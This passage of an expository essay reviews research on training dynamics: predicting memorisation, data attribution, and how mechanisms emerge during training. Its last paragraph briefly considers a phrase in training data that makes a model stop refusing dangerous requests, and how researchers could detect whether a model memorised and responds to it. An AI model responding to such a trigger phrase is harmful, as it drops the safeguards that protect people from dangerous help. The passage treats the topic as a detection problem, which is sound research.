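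The study used only ten datasets, and even its largest language models were small by current standards. The results also concern what models get right, not how they do it. More arithmetic in the training data can help two models even if one learns a procedure for adding and the other memorises sums.

### The case for studying training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers spend too much effort describing finished models and correcting their faults. They want a science of training dynamics, meaning how a model's properties develop during training. An account of that process could apply to every model it produces, not just to one set of weights. Lillicrap and Kording had also recommended studying learning, but for a different reason. They thought trained weights had no compact description.

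The paper proposes three signs of progress. Researchers should first be able to predict a property before training ends, then intervene when training is going wrong, and finally design training that reliably produces the properties they want. They can already predict a model's overall loss fairly well from its size and training budget, but other properties are harder to predict. For example, nobody can reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise, though partly trained copies of the model are a better guide than fully trained smaller models. This difference between loss and memorisation fits what Khaddaj and colleagues found, which is that averages carried over between sizes better than individual cases did.

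Studying how a mechanism developed during training can also correct an explanation of the finished network. Some image classifiers have neurons that respond to only one class, such as a breed of dog, and researchers once thought these neurons were a promising way to understand the network. Later work found that such neurons could harm performance, and then that they were left over from an early stage of training. In another case, researchers noticed that language models suddenly developed an internal representation of grammar shortly before they got better at grammatical tasks. The researchers changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement.

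One objection is that training is too random for a useful theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and that a theory can predict averages without predicting every detail. This is a good reply if someone wants to know what a training method usually produces, but a released model comes from a single run, which may differ from the average.

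Data attribution looks for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. One version estimates the average effect of leaving out an example and training the model again with the data in a new order. Another estimates how much that example affected a particular model, given the actual order of its training data. If a page about an athlete came near the end of one run, it may have affected that model strongly, because later examples tend to have more influence, even if its average effect over many runs is small. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse these two measures.

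Neither approach shows how the model computes its answer. An account of training might correctly predict that a small transformer will learn to add numbers around a circle. But someone still has to test a particular network or examine its weights to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza method.

The same is true of a phrase that makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests. If researchers know the phrase, they can search the training data for it and estimate how likely a model is to memorise it. They would still have to check whether this model memorised the phrase and whether it responds to it.
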